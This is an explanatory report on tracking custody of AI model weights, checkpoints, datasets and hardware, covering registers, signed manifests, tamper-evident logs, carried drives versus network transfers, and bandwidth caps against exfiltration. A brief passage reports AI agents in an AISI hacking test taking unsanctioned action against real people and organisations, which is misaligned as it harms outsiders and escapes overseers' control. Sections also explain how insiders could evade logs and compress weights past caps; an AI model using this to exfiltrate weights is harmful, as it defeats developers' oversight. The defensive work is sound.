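# Custody of AI model weights, training data and hardware when they are carried or uploaded

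## What is being tracked, and why ordinary custody rules fit it badly

Custody of AI artefacts means knowing who holds the files and machines behind an AI model, where they are, and how they got there. An artefact is anything a developer needs to keep track of, such as the file that contains a trained model, a saved stage of its training, a dataset, a portable drive, a server or a chip. Some cost more than a hundred million dollars to make, and some could help a stranger do serious harm, so developers try to keep them with people they know. The usual custody rules developed around physical objects, such as a bloodstained shirt or a bag of seized narcotics. But most of what an AI developer holds is data, which a person can copy and take out of a building while the original stays in place.

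### The artefacts

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that the model learned in training. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of California's 2025 law on large AI developers, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

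The US research organisation RAND (2024) put weights at the centre of its work on AI security because they condense everything that went into training. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated thousands of years of processor time and a reported $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that expense. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning its internal layout, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

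A checkpoint is a snapshot of a model partway through training. It contains the weights and the running values of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights at each step. The model can answer questions without the optimiser's values, but according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a training run cannot successfully restart without them. Someone who steals a checkpoint can therefore continue the developer's training run from the point where the checkpoint was saved.

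Training datasets are harder to call anyone's property. RAND points out that developers often scrape them from public sources or buy them from brokers, so the developer rarely has sole control. Private conversations with customers and answers written by paid experts are exceptions. There are also various smaller files, such as add-ons that adapt a model to one task, caches of half-finished work, and the stored memory of AI agents. "Model state" means everything saved that lets a model run or resume, from the weights to these smaller files.

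The physical artefacts are drives, servers and accelerators (chips built for training and running AI models). Drives and servers need tracking both as valuable objects and for the data they hold.

Some of a developer's most valuable secrets are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that these generally do not exist as one digital object but are spread over code, documents and people's heads. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of them away, and no custody record will show it.

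### Two meanings of "dual-use"

Officials and researchers often describe advanced AI as dual-use, and they can mean two different things by it.

In export law, a dual-use item has both civil and military uses. The European Union's definition, in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, covers software and technology as well as goods. *Definition of dual-use items*, on Luxembourg's government portal Guichet.lu, gives the examples of a computer of a certain capacity that could be used to make missiles and a naturally occurring virus such as Ebola. The relevant factors under this meaning are the item's military application and its recipient abroad.

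In research policy, the term covers knowledge that anyone, not just a military, could use for good or harm. California's legislature described AI similarly. The findings that open its law list medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science among the benefits, and AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the dangers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It lists *storing* a model, along with developing, using and deploying it, among the developer activities that might contribute to such harm.

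The two meanings do not always cover the same items. An accelerator may need an export licence but be harmless on its own. A model that gives expert help with a pathogen is dangerous even if a stolen copy never leaves the city, and a developer that considers only export rules will overlook that theft.

### How big the files are

To keep its numbers consistent, this report uses an invented model with one trillion parameters, called the example model from here on. That is an ordinary size for a large model in 2026. Among models whose weights anyone can download, *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) lists GLM-5.1 at 754 billion parameters, Kimi K2.6 at 1.1 trillion and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion.

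The size of the weights depends on how many bits the developer uses to store each parameter. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes (TB, a trillion bytes), and at 8 bits they take up 1 TB.

A checkpoint is much larger. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, set out the arithmetic for the usual method, in which the model computes with 16-bit weights while the optimiser keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy, so that very small adjustments do not vanish in rounding. The common optimiser, Adam, also keeps two running values for every parameter, one tracking the recent direction of its adjustments and the other their size. In bytes per parameter:

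2 (16-bit weights) + 4 (master weights) + 4 + 4 (the two optimiser values) = 14

A checkpoint of the example model is therefore 14 TB. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio as a minimum, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

These sizes used to offer some protection. RAND assumed in 2024 that the size of frontier models would make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. That is still a reasonable assumption for copies sent over a network, since terabytes of outgoing traffic are hard to hide, but a poor one for copies carried out in a pocket. Samsung began selling portable drives of up to 8 TB on 31 August 2026, with a list price of $2,699.99 for the faster 8 TB model, the P9 (Samsung, 2026). The P9 weighs 96 grams (Udinmwen, *Samsung crams 8TB into a tiny portable SSD that weighs 96 grams*, 2026).

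| Saved form of the example model | Bytes per parameter | Size | Share of one 8 TB pocket drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB | one eighth |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB | one quarter |
| Full checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB | one and three quarters |

So the full checkpoint needs two pocket drives or one larger drive. Seagate (2026) sells 20 and 24 TB desktop drives that use a single USB-C cable for power and data.

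Compression shrinks the files further. *BitSnap* (2025) reports a method that cuts the weights in a checkpoint by a factor of 16 and the optimiser's values by a factor of 2. If those ratios held for the example model, its checkpoint would be about 6.1 TB and fit on one P9. Developers also now publish models at around 4 bits per parameter. According to figures in Willison's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026), the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters and takes up 893 GB. That is less than half the size of the example model's 16-bit file, even though DeepSeek's model has many more parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, with 2.8 trillion parameters stored mostly at 4 bits, should need roughly 1.5 TB.

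### Where the idea of custody comes from

A custodian is the named person or body answerable for an artefact at a given moment. A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held it, where and when, with each handover signed for.

Both ideas come from the handling of evidence. A court wants to know that the drugs presented at trial are the ones the police seized. The West Virginia Judiciary's *chain of custody* entry defines the term as accounting for continuous possession, with narcotics in a drug trial as the example, so that nobody can substitute the evidence or tamper with it. NIST's *chain of custody*, an entry in the US standards agency's computer-security glossary, says the record covers each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of collection or transfer, and the purpose of the transfer. NIST's *Chain Of Custody*, in the agency's forensic lexicon, extends the record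 to the item's final return or disposal. People who look after narcotics or nuclear material also count or weigh what they hold and compare it with their records.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has extended chain of custody to computer systems. *Chain Of Custody and Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2023) advises operators to log every transaction, electronically or on paper, so that there is evidence when someone breaks the chain.

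Ordinary custody rules depend on facts about physical objects that are too obvious to write down. An object is in one place at a time, it is gone from where it was if somebody takes it, and it stays recognisably the same thing.

### What changes when the item is data

**A copy leaves the original in place.** A US criminal case, *United States v. Aleynikov* (Second Circuit, 2012), shows the trouble this causes. Sergey Aleynikov was a programmer who worked on Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading system. On his last day at the bank, in June 2009, he encrypted more than 500,000 lines of source code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. At home he downloaded the code and copied some of it to other devices. Four weeks later he flew to Chicago to meet his new employer, carrying parts of the code on a laptop and a flash drive. FBI agents arrested him on his return.

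A jury convicted Aleynikov, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. The appeals court reversed. One of the two charges was moving stolen "goods" across state lines. The court held that there were no stolen goods, because Aleynikov had not taken physical control of anything and Goldman could still use its code. Putting the code on a flash drive afterwards did not turn it into a stolen object. The other charge, theft of a trade secret, failed because the statute as then worded did not cover what he did. Congress broadened the statute later that year.

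In 2013 the same court upheld the conviction of Samarth Agrawal, a trader at another bank, for very similar conduct. Agrawal had printed out thousands of pages of code, according to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Affirms Conviction for Theft of Computer Code* (2013), and paper is a physical object that can be stolen. New York's highest court later upheld a state conviction of Aleynikov too, so someone who copies code can still be prosecuted. But the courts took nine years to settle whether a man who left with a copy had taken anything tangible, and a custody rule written around "removal" of an item runs into the same difficulty.

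**A stocktake does not detect copying.** Missing narcotics show up as a shortage at the next stocktake, but if someone copies the example model, every original file is still in place and the new copy is somewhere the stocktake doesn't cover. The only trace may be a log entry, which the person copying may be able to delete. Aleynikov, for example, deleted his command history after the upload.

The number of legitimate copies also keeps changing. Large training runs are often interrupted, so developers save checkpoints frequently to limit lost work. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day stretch of training at Meta with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. Each processor saves its own piece, called a shard, so a checkpoint consists of many files. In the prototype that Han and colleagues built, the software keeps recent changes in a machine's own memory, copies them to a neighbouring machine,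 sends full snapshots to remote storage, and later clears the older copies from memory. No one signs for these transfers. A stray copy left by this routine work may also be less well protected than the original, and RAND lists less secure additional copies among the ways weights can be stolen.

**A derivative no longer matches the original.** An evidence clerk can recognise a shirt by sight, but files are identified by comparing them bit by bit or by comparing their hashes, short numbers that change if any bit of the file changes. Both methods fail once someone converts the file. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face published a version in another file format. *Kimi K3 GGUF* (hudabey) describes the conversion of the model's main block of weights as pure rearrangement, which changes the order of the bytes but leaves every one of those weights identical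 to Moonshot's. The converted model is the same for any practical purpose, but a file comparison would report a mismatch. NVIDIA (2026) released its own version in August, recompressed into a different 4-bit number format. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small dataset, changes the weights themselves. A thief who stores the example model at 8 bits instead of 16 has a working model in a file half the size, and that file matches nothing on the developer's list.

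### Three things a measure might secure

People who talk about "securing" weights may mean any of three things. Confidentiality means nobody unauthorised can read the artefact. Integrity means nobody has altered it. Accountability means someone can show from records who held it at each moment. An accountability gap is any time, place or copy for which nobody can show this.

Suppose an employee takes the example model to another site on an encrypted drive and leaves it on a train. The encryption protects confidentiality as long as the key was not with the drive, but accountability is lost because the developer cannot say where the drive is or who has it. If the drive turns up a week later, a matching hash will show that the file is intact, but not whether anyone copied the encrypted contents in the meantime. A complete set of signatures would identify everyone who held the drive, but any of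 them who also had the key could have copied the model without the record showing it.

Laws and guidance tend to cover some of these aims and leave out others. RAND's study covers only theft and copying, and treats integrity as important but out of scope. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised "modification or transfer", which covers integrity and confidentiality. The clause does not require a developer to list its copies or name a custodian for each, so a developer could comply fully without knowing how many copies exist.

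### The tasks of custody

Keeping custody of AI artefacts involves a series of tasks, which roughly follow the life of a copy:

1. Record every copy in a register, the organisation's list of its copies and of the devices and places that hold them, and establish which copy is which.
2. Decide whether to move a copy over a network or on a drive.
3. Carry the drive from one site to another.
4. Take a drive or laptop across a border.
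5. Control the copies that people make by uploading, and those that outsiders hold.
6. Track accelerators and servers, and find devices that nobody has registered.
7. Count the holdings, and act when something is missing.
8. Erase copies that are no longer needed, and prove that they are gone.

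## Recording every copy and proving which copy it is

A developer can look after only the copies it knows about, so custody starts with a register of them. Software copies model files all the time, so the developer needs a rule for which copies to record. Because the copies are identical, it also needs a way to show that a file on a device is the copy recorded in a given entry.

### What the rules and guidance ask for

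RAND's 2024 report describes five levels of security for model weights, defined by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies, and Level 5 should withstand the operations those agencies prioritize most. RAND advises developers to gather all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems with controlled access, and to let fewer people access the weights. Keeping fewer copies also means there are fewer to record in the register.

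Other good advice is to keep more copies. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, recommends keeping several copies of training data in separate places and rehashing them periodically, so that an attack on one copy does not ruin the rest. Developers back up weights for similar reasons. Each extra copy protects against loss and tampering, but it can also be stolen. A developer can reconcile the two pieces of advice by deciding in advance where the backups go and registering each one.

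The EU has gone further and asked for a register. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced general-purpose models, those that EU law treats as posing systemic risk. An appendix on unreleased weights pairs each aim with a measure. One aim is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations", and the measure is a secure internal register of those devices and locations. Developers should also:

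- control access on every device that stores weights, with an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged device (one outside the company's control, such as a personal laptop);
- encrypt stored weights as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that holds keys apart from the rest of the machine;
- decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that empties when the power goes off;
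- admit only the staff they need to data centres, and inspect the sites regularly for unauthorised people and devices.

A developer may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim, but must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

The measure does not quite match its aim, which concerns copies, because the register lists devices and places. A company could satisfy the wording by entering a storage cluster once, whether the cluster holds ten copies or ten thousand. The appendix also does not require a named custodian for each copy. Elsewhere, the Code assigns responsibility for risk to boards, executives and teams. The AI Office receives a description of the security measures, but the register stays inside the company.

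These duties last until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, so they cover the weights behind a commercial chatbot as well as those of a model still in the laboratory. The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. As open models improve, a developer's older models become exempt, and the commitment no longer requires the developer to know where their copies are. This is reasonable if the concern is misuse, because a thief could download a better model for free, but the old weights may still be a valuable trade secret.

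### The legal force of the EU Code

The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of these models to give them adequate cybersecurity protection. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing from the US law firm Wilson Sonsini. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

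The European Commission accepts the Code as a way of showing compliance. In September 2026, its *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not on the list. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). The FAQ also states that signatories may need time to put the measures in place, particularly those on security, and that the AI Office will treat signatories that have not finished as acting in good faith. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

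So a developer without a register has not automatically broken the law, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its security is adequate without one. That would be difficult after a theft.

Britain also has a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which the UK government wrote partly as the basis for an international standard. According to *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the code's fifth principle is that developers and system operators should keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how the assets depend on one another, and should track and secure them. Developers should also give confidential training data and model weights proportionate protection. The British inventory is broader than the EU register because it covers assets of every kind. Recording dependencies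 is useful for models because a developer that knows which copies came from which can find all the descendants of a compromised checkpoint.

### What counts as a copy

A workable rule is to count any stored data that someone could use to run the model, alone or with other data they might obtain. This includes backups, checkpoints, compressed and converted versions, and fine-tuned models. Encrypted copies count too, since the key may leak later. A single shard is useless by itself, but it counts as part of a copy because a thief can collect the others.

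Applying this rule to every file would swamp the register. Suppose the developer trains the example model for 90 days and saves a 14 TB checkpoint every half hour. That makes 4,320 checkpoints, or about 60,000 TB if the software never deleted any. In practice, the software deletes most checkpoints soon after saving them, and nobody could sign for each one.

The sensible compromise is to register the pool of checkpoints on the training cluster's storage system as one entry, with the system's location, its custodian and the rule for how many checkpoints it keeps. A checkpoint gets its own entry when someone decides to preserve it, or when it leaves the pool for another system, a portable drive or another company. The register can't show which checkpoints were in the pool at a given time, and it will miss any that leave without being detected by monitoring.

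Weights in a running server's memory need similar treatment. They disappear when the power goes off, but until then software on the server can write them to a disk. The simplest answer is to register each server that may load the model and to treat anything the server saves as a new copy.

### What an entry contains

Here is an invented entry for one copy of the example model, on a portable drive in a safe. The hashes are shortened.

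| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | EM-W16-007 |
| Artefact | Example model, 16-bit weights, 2 TB in 400 files |
| Hash of the manifest | 9f2c…b71e |
| Hash of the encrypted container | 41d0…8ea3 |
| Sensitivity | Highest (unreleased weights) |
| Device and serial number | 8 TB portable drive, PX-204417 |
| Place | Safe 3, Site A |
| Custodian | Marta Dolan, storage operations |
| Parent artefact | Checkpoint EM-CK-0188 |
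| Created and approved | 1 December 2026, by two named approvers |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 (erase or renew) |

Each copy gets its own identifier, even if its contents are identical to those of another copy. The custodian is a person rather than a department, so that a specific individual can account for where the drive was on a given day.

The manifest hash identifies the model and is the same for every faithful copy of these 400 files. The container hash, computed from the single large encrypted file that holds the weights on this drive, can distinguish one copy from another. If the developer encrypts each copy with a fresh key, each container has different bytes and therefore its own hash. A guard or courier can check that hash without the key, and so without being able to read the model. The hash can't distinguish a container from a duplicate of it, because both contain the same bytes.

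Whoever makes the copy has to fill in the parent field at the time, because nobody can identify the original from the hash of a converted or recompressed model. The expiry date keeps the list from growing indefinitely by forcing somebody to decide every month whether the copy should still exist.

A complete register would also be very useful to a thief because it shows where everything is and who has it, so it needs the same protection as the weights.

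### Who may make a copy

Under the EU Code, developers should explicitly authorise the people and software that may access unreleased weights, and review the list at least every six months. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve a model before it goes into production, and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model is the authorised checkpoint. Copies that leave a monitored system deserve at least as much care, because they are harder to get back.

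*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a way to record such decisions. Each approval goes into the same log as the technical events, with the name of the person who decided, the reason, the items it covers, any conditions and links to supporting documents. The log also includes waivers, which let someone depart from the normal rules for a limited time or purpose. A strict version can require a logged approval before any deployment.

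A developer could apply the same rule to copying. An engineer requests a copy, giving a purpose and an end date, and two other people approve the request. The copying software checks for the approval, makes the copy, hashes it and writes the register entry. The custodian then confirms that the drive has arrived. The software should write the entry because people in a hurry forget to. This only works if engineers have no easier way to copy the files, but an administrator with full control of a storage system usually has one.

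### Hashes, manifests and signatures

To hash a file, a program reads it from beginning to end. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 256-bit result, usually written as 64 letters and digits. There are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, so the chance that a damaged file produces the right one is negligible. At an assumed reading speed of 2 GB a second, hashing the 2 TB of weights takes about 17 minutes, and hashing the full checkpoint takes almost two hours.

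The example model's weights consist of 400 files of 5 gigabytes each, and the developer establishes their identity like this:

1. A program hashes each file.
2. It writes a manifest with one line per file, giving the name, size and hash.
3. It hashes the manifest. Changing, adding or removing any file would change the manifest, so this one hash stands for the whole set.
4. An authorised person or system signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds.
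5. Later, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, hash the files again and compare the results with the manifest.

The manifest would be about 40 kilobytes, one fifty-millionth the size of the model. If one file fails the check, the developer can use the manifest to identify it and replace 5 gigabytes instead of all 2 terabytes.

The manifest needs a signature as well as hashes because an attacker who can edit it could replace a file with a poisoned one, hash the new file and update the manifest to match. The attacker can't produce a valid signature on the edited manifest without the private key, so the key should not be stored on the machine that holds the weights.

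For weights, this procedure is called model signing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed records for every checkpoint, including the sources of the training data, the training settings and the test results. A valid signature shows that the key holder approved exactly these files. The signature will still be valid if the model was sabotaged before the key holder approved it.

A matching hash also does not show whether anyone has copied a file, because reading a file does not change it. If the drive from Safe 3 went missing for a weekend, the developer would need other evidence, such as a record of the device's activity or an intact seal on its case, to tell whether anyone had copied it.

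### A log that shows tampering

The register shows where copies are now, and a log shows how they got there. An ordinary log is a text file that an administrator can edit. Ojewale and colleagues make editing visible by chaining the entries together. Each entry records the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and the model, dataset or deployment concerned. It also contains the hash of the entry before it:

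hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(contents of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

The first entry contains the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous entry's hash. Suppose entry 51 records the approval for the drive, entry 52 the copying and entry 53 the drive's arrival in the safe. If someone later deletes entry 52, entry 53 still contains its hash, which doesn't match entry 51. To check the log, an auditor's program recomputes every hash in order and reports the first mismatch.

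The chain has two weaknesses. Computing a hash requires no secret, so a person who controls the whole log can change entry 52 and recompute every later hash, leaving a consistent chain with a false history. Replaying the chain also doesn't reveal whether its last few entries have been removed, although Ojewale and colleagues say it can confirm that nobody has truncated the log. An insider covering their tracks would want to remove those last entries, as Aleynikov did with his command history.

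The same paper describes two remedies. Each person or system that writes to the log can sign its own entries, so that nobody else can rewrite them. The developer can also deposit the latest hash with an outside timestamping service at regular intervals. An insider can then remove or rewrite only entries made since the last deposit, which is at most an hour of entries if deposits are hourly.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small version in Python to show that the idea is practical. It attaches to common training software and automatically records each saved checkpoint. They have not shown that it would withstand a determined insider at a real developer. Any log of this kind also misses copies that are not reported to it. If someone plugs a drive into a server and uses the operating system's ordinary copy command, no entry is created unless other software monitors for such copying.

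### The cost of recording training

Hashes work well for a finished model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers regularly check the models they are serving against reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. During training, the weights change at every step, so developers have no stable reference to check against.

A complete history would need a snapshot of every training step. Banerjee and Aarne list what each snapshot might contain: the weights before and after, the optimiser's values, the training data used, the random numbers and more. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. If training the example model takes 100,000 steps and each leaves a 14 TB checkpoint, the record comes to 1.4 million TB, enough to fill 175,000 of the 8 TB pocket drives. Each checkpoint would also be another copy that could be stolen.

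Keeping a hash for each step and a full checkpoint for every thousandth would take far less storage than keeping a full checkpoint for every step. The hashes would take up about 3 megabytes and the 100 checkpoints 1,400 TB, though hashing 14 TB at every step would slow training down. An auditor could start from one checkpoint, repeat the next thousand steps and check whether the hashes match. This works only if training gives exactly the same result each time, which at present it generally does not. Banerjee and Aarne consider repeatable training a promising direction for research. Until it is practical at this scale, a developer can show what it had at each saved checkpoint, but has much weaker evidence about what happened in between.

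### A double record in practice

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in China, describes a working system for tracking models. The team further trained two of DeepSeek's V4 models to solve planning and scheduling problems. The system recorded two rounds of training, conversion to the file format used on Hugging Face, deployment on a server and testing.

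At the end of each stage, the software writes a manifest next to the output and puts a copy in a central registry. For a converted model, the manifest lists an identifier, the training run and checkpoint it came from, and the folder that holds it. The launch software reads this manifest before putting the model on a server, then writes another for the deployment. An engineer who sees a surprising test score can follow the manifests back to the original training run. Because each manifest is stored with the files it describes, it is still available if the central registry is down or another team receives the folder.

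The team also grades each link in the chain. A link gets the highest grade if one stage read the manifest that the previous stage had written. It gets a lower grade if the software inferred it because one stage loaded its checkpoint from the folder where another had saved one, since someone could have replaced the folder's contents in between. Information that does not exist is recorded as "missing". A column like this would help most registers show more accurately what is known, particularly about old models. The team can also add earlier runs to the registry from their surviving files, and readers can see from the grades which links were reconstructed.

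The team designed the system to make experiments traceable, and it would need additions before it could serve for custody. The fields the team describes do not include a hash, a signature or a custodian. A more fundamental problem is that a manifest stored beside the files gets copied with them. If someone duplicates the folder, both folders have the same manifest and identifier, so each looks like the registered copy. Because the manifest identifies only the model, telling the copies apart requires the central entry, which records the device and serial number. Tracing a leaked model to a particular copy is a separate problem that requires hidden marks or other evidence.

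### Can outsiders tell which model they are using?

Regulators and customers rely on published safety tests, which are informative only if the company tested the model it now serves. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked whether an outsider could establish this. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and seven hosts, which run models made by others. One researcher scored each company on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary customer access, and supported the scores with more than 270 pieces of evidence. The other then checked whether the evidence justified the scores.

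| What the company makes public | Companies out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| A name that always refers to one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of the versions that general names currently point to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to verify that the model served is the one in the report | 0 |

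These companies test their models and publish a good deal about the testing, but they leave out the link between a safety report and the model's files. So nobody outside the companies can fully connect a report to the model that answers their questions.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report does not identify which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anthropic came closest to fully linking its test results to a released version. According to its report on Claude Opus 4.7, the tests used the final released version, although some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

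Hosting services also make copies harder to track. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A developer's register that marked the model as retired in April would have been wrong about where it was still running. The same weights can also behave differently on different hosts, because hosts may store them at different precision. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, publicly stated which precision it used.

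Abraham and Bucknall could see only what the companies disclose. A company with a low score may still keep an internal register, and OpenAI may know which file produced each number in its report. Outsiders could in principle run their own tests to look for discrepancies, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid or may discourage this. A hash of the weights would not reveal every change in how a model behaves, because a company can alter the model's standing instructions or safety filters without changing the weights.

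One host, Replicate, shows that a better link is feasible. It identifies every deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can record the hash and request the same version months later. The tester still has to trust Replicate to run the version matching the hash, which is why Banerjee and Aarne would like the hardware to check this.

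## Choosing between a network transfer and a carried drive

A developer that has approved a copy for another site can send it over a network or have someone carry it there on a drive. The choice affects how long the move takes, who might intercept the copy, what evidence remains afterwards and how many people take part. A network is the obvious choice for most files, but a recent draft standard requires a drive for the weights of the most capable models.

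### Speed

Network speeds are usually given in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, which have 8 bits each, so:

time in seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

The example model's 16-bit weights are 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending them at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours. At the same speed, the 14 TB checkpoint takes 31 hours and an 80 TB training dataset takes 7.4 days. Real transfers take somewhat longer because links rarely run at their full rated speed.

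A carried drive takes as long as the journey plus the copying at each end. Suppose the journey takes three hours and the drives read and write at 2 GB a second, one drive at a time. The weights would take 17 minutes to copy at each end, or 3.6 hours including the journey. The dataset would fill ten 8 TB drives and take about 25 hours in total.

| What moves | Network at 1 Gbit/s | Network at 10 Gbit/s | Carried, three-hour journey | Network capped at 100 kB/s |
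|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 3.6 hours | 231 days |
| Checkpoint, 14 TB | 31 hours | 3.1 hours | 6.9 hours | 4.4 years |
| Dataset, 80 TB | 7.4 days | 18 hours | 25 hours | 25 years |

In every row, the drive is faster than the 1 Gbit/s link but slower than the 10 Gbit/s link. A developer with fast links between its sites therefore has little reason to carry a drive for speed, but it might still do so for the reason shown in the last column.

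### Exposure, evidence and people

Encryption protects a copy about equally well whether it is sent over a network or carried on a drive, provided the key travels separately. The larger risk with a network is that a link fast enough to move 2 TB in an afternoon for the developer can do the same for an intruder, who may be in another country. To get at a drive, a thief has to come near it or recruit someone who handles it.

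Both routes have known attacks. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists wiretaps, eavesdropping and the reading of signals that leak from equipment. It also lists direct physical access, planted portable devices and digital access to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. A developer that switches to drives therefore still has to worry about spies, though fewer of them can reach the target.

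Network transfers tend to leave better evidence than carried drives. On 28 July 2026 the security team at AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

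That response is quick, but in one hour a thief with a 10 Gbit/s link could still send out 4.5 TB, more than twice the size of the example model's weights. At 100 kB/s, the thief could send out only 360 MB in the same time, less than one five-thousandth of the weights.

Carrying a drive leaves a record of signatures and perhaps camera footage, but someone who has both the drive and its key can copy the contents without creating outgoing network traffic that others might notice.

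Carrying a drive involves more people than a network transfer. One engineer can start a network transfer, though administrators along the route may be able to interfere with it. A drive needs people to approve the copy, someone to write it, someone to carry it and a custodian to receive it. Any of them might be careless or take a bribe. But they are also witnesses, and a lone insider will find it harder to send out an unapproved copy if the normal route requires several colleagues.

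### Capping what can leave

A developer can deliberately slow its outgoing network link to limit theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever method they used. Unlike most other defences, this limit works even if the attack goes undetected.

A cap only delays a theft, so its value depends on the length of the delay. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a different defence that similarly aims to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. At 100 kB/s, a thief would need to go unnoticed for 231 days to get all of the example model's weights. By then the developer may have found the thief or replaced the model.

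A cap on outgoing bandwidth also limits legitimate users, because their answers leave through the same link. If a token of text takes up about 4 bytes, a 100 kB/s cap allows 25,000 tokens a second, enough for 500 people each receiving 50 tokens a second. That might suit a research team but not a popular chatbot.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial remedy. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer that compresses its outputs can serve the same users under a tighter cap. For the most capable models, the paper also suggests placing a weaker "gateway" model outside the cap. The gateway would send questions to the strong model, receive answers of only a few bits, and write the full text for the user.

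Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that compression to about 1 bit per parameter is probably feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. The example model would then shrink to 125 GB and take about 14.5 days to send. To get back to 231 days, the developer would have to lower the cap to about 6 kB/s, which would serve only 31 people at the same rate per person. A developer should therefore base its cap on the smallest file from which someone could rebuild a useful model, which may be much smaller than any file on its own disks.

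### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard, published as version 0.1 in March 2026, bases a whole data-centre design on a cap of this kind. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's levels. The standard is voluntary and adds AI requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. This first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specially designed chips, so that developers could reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

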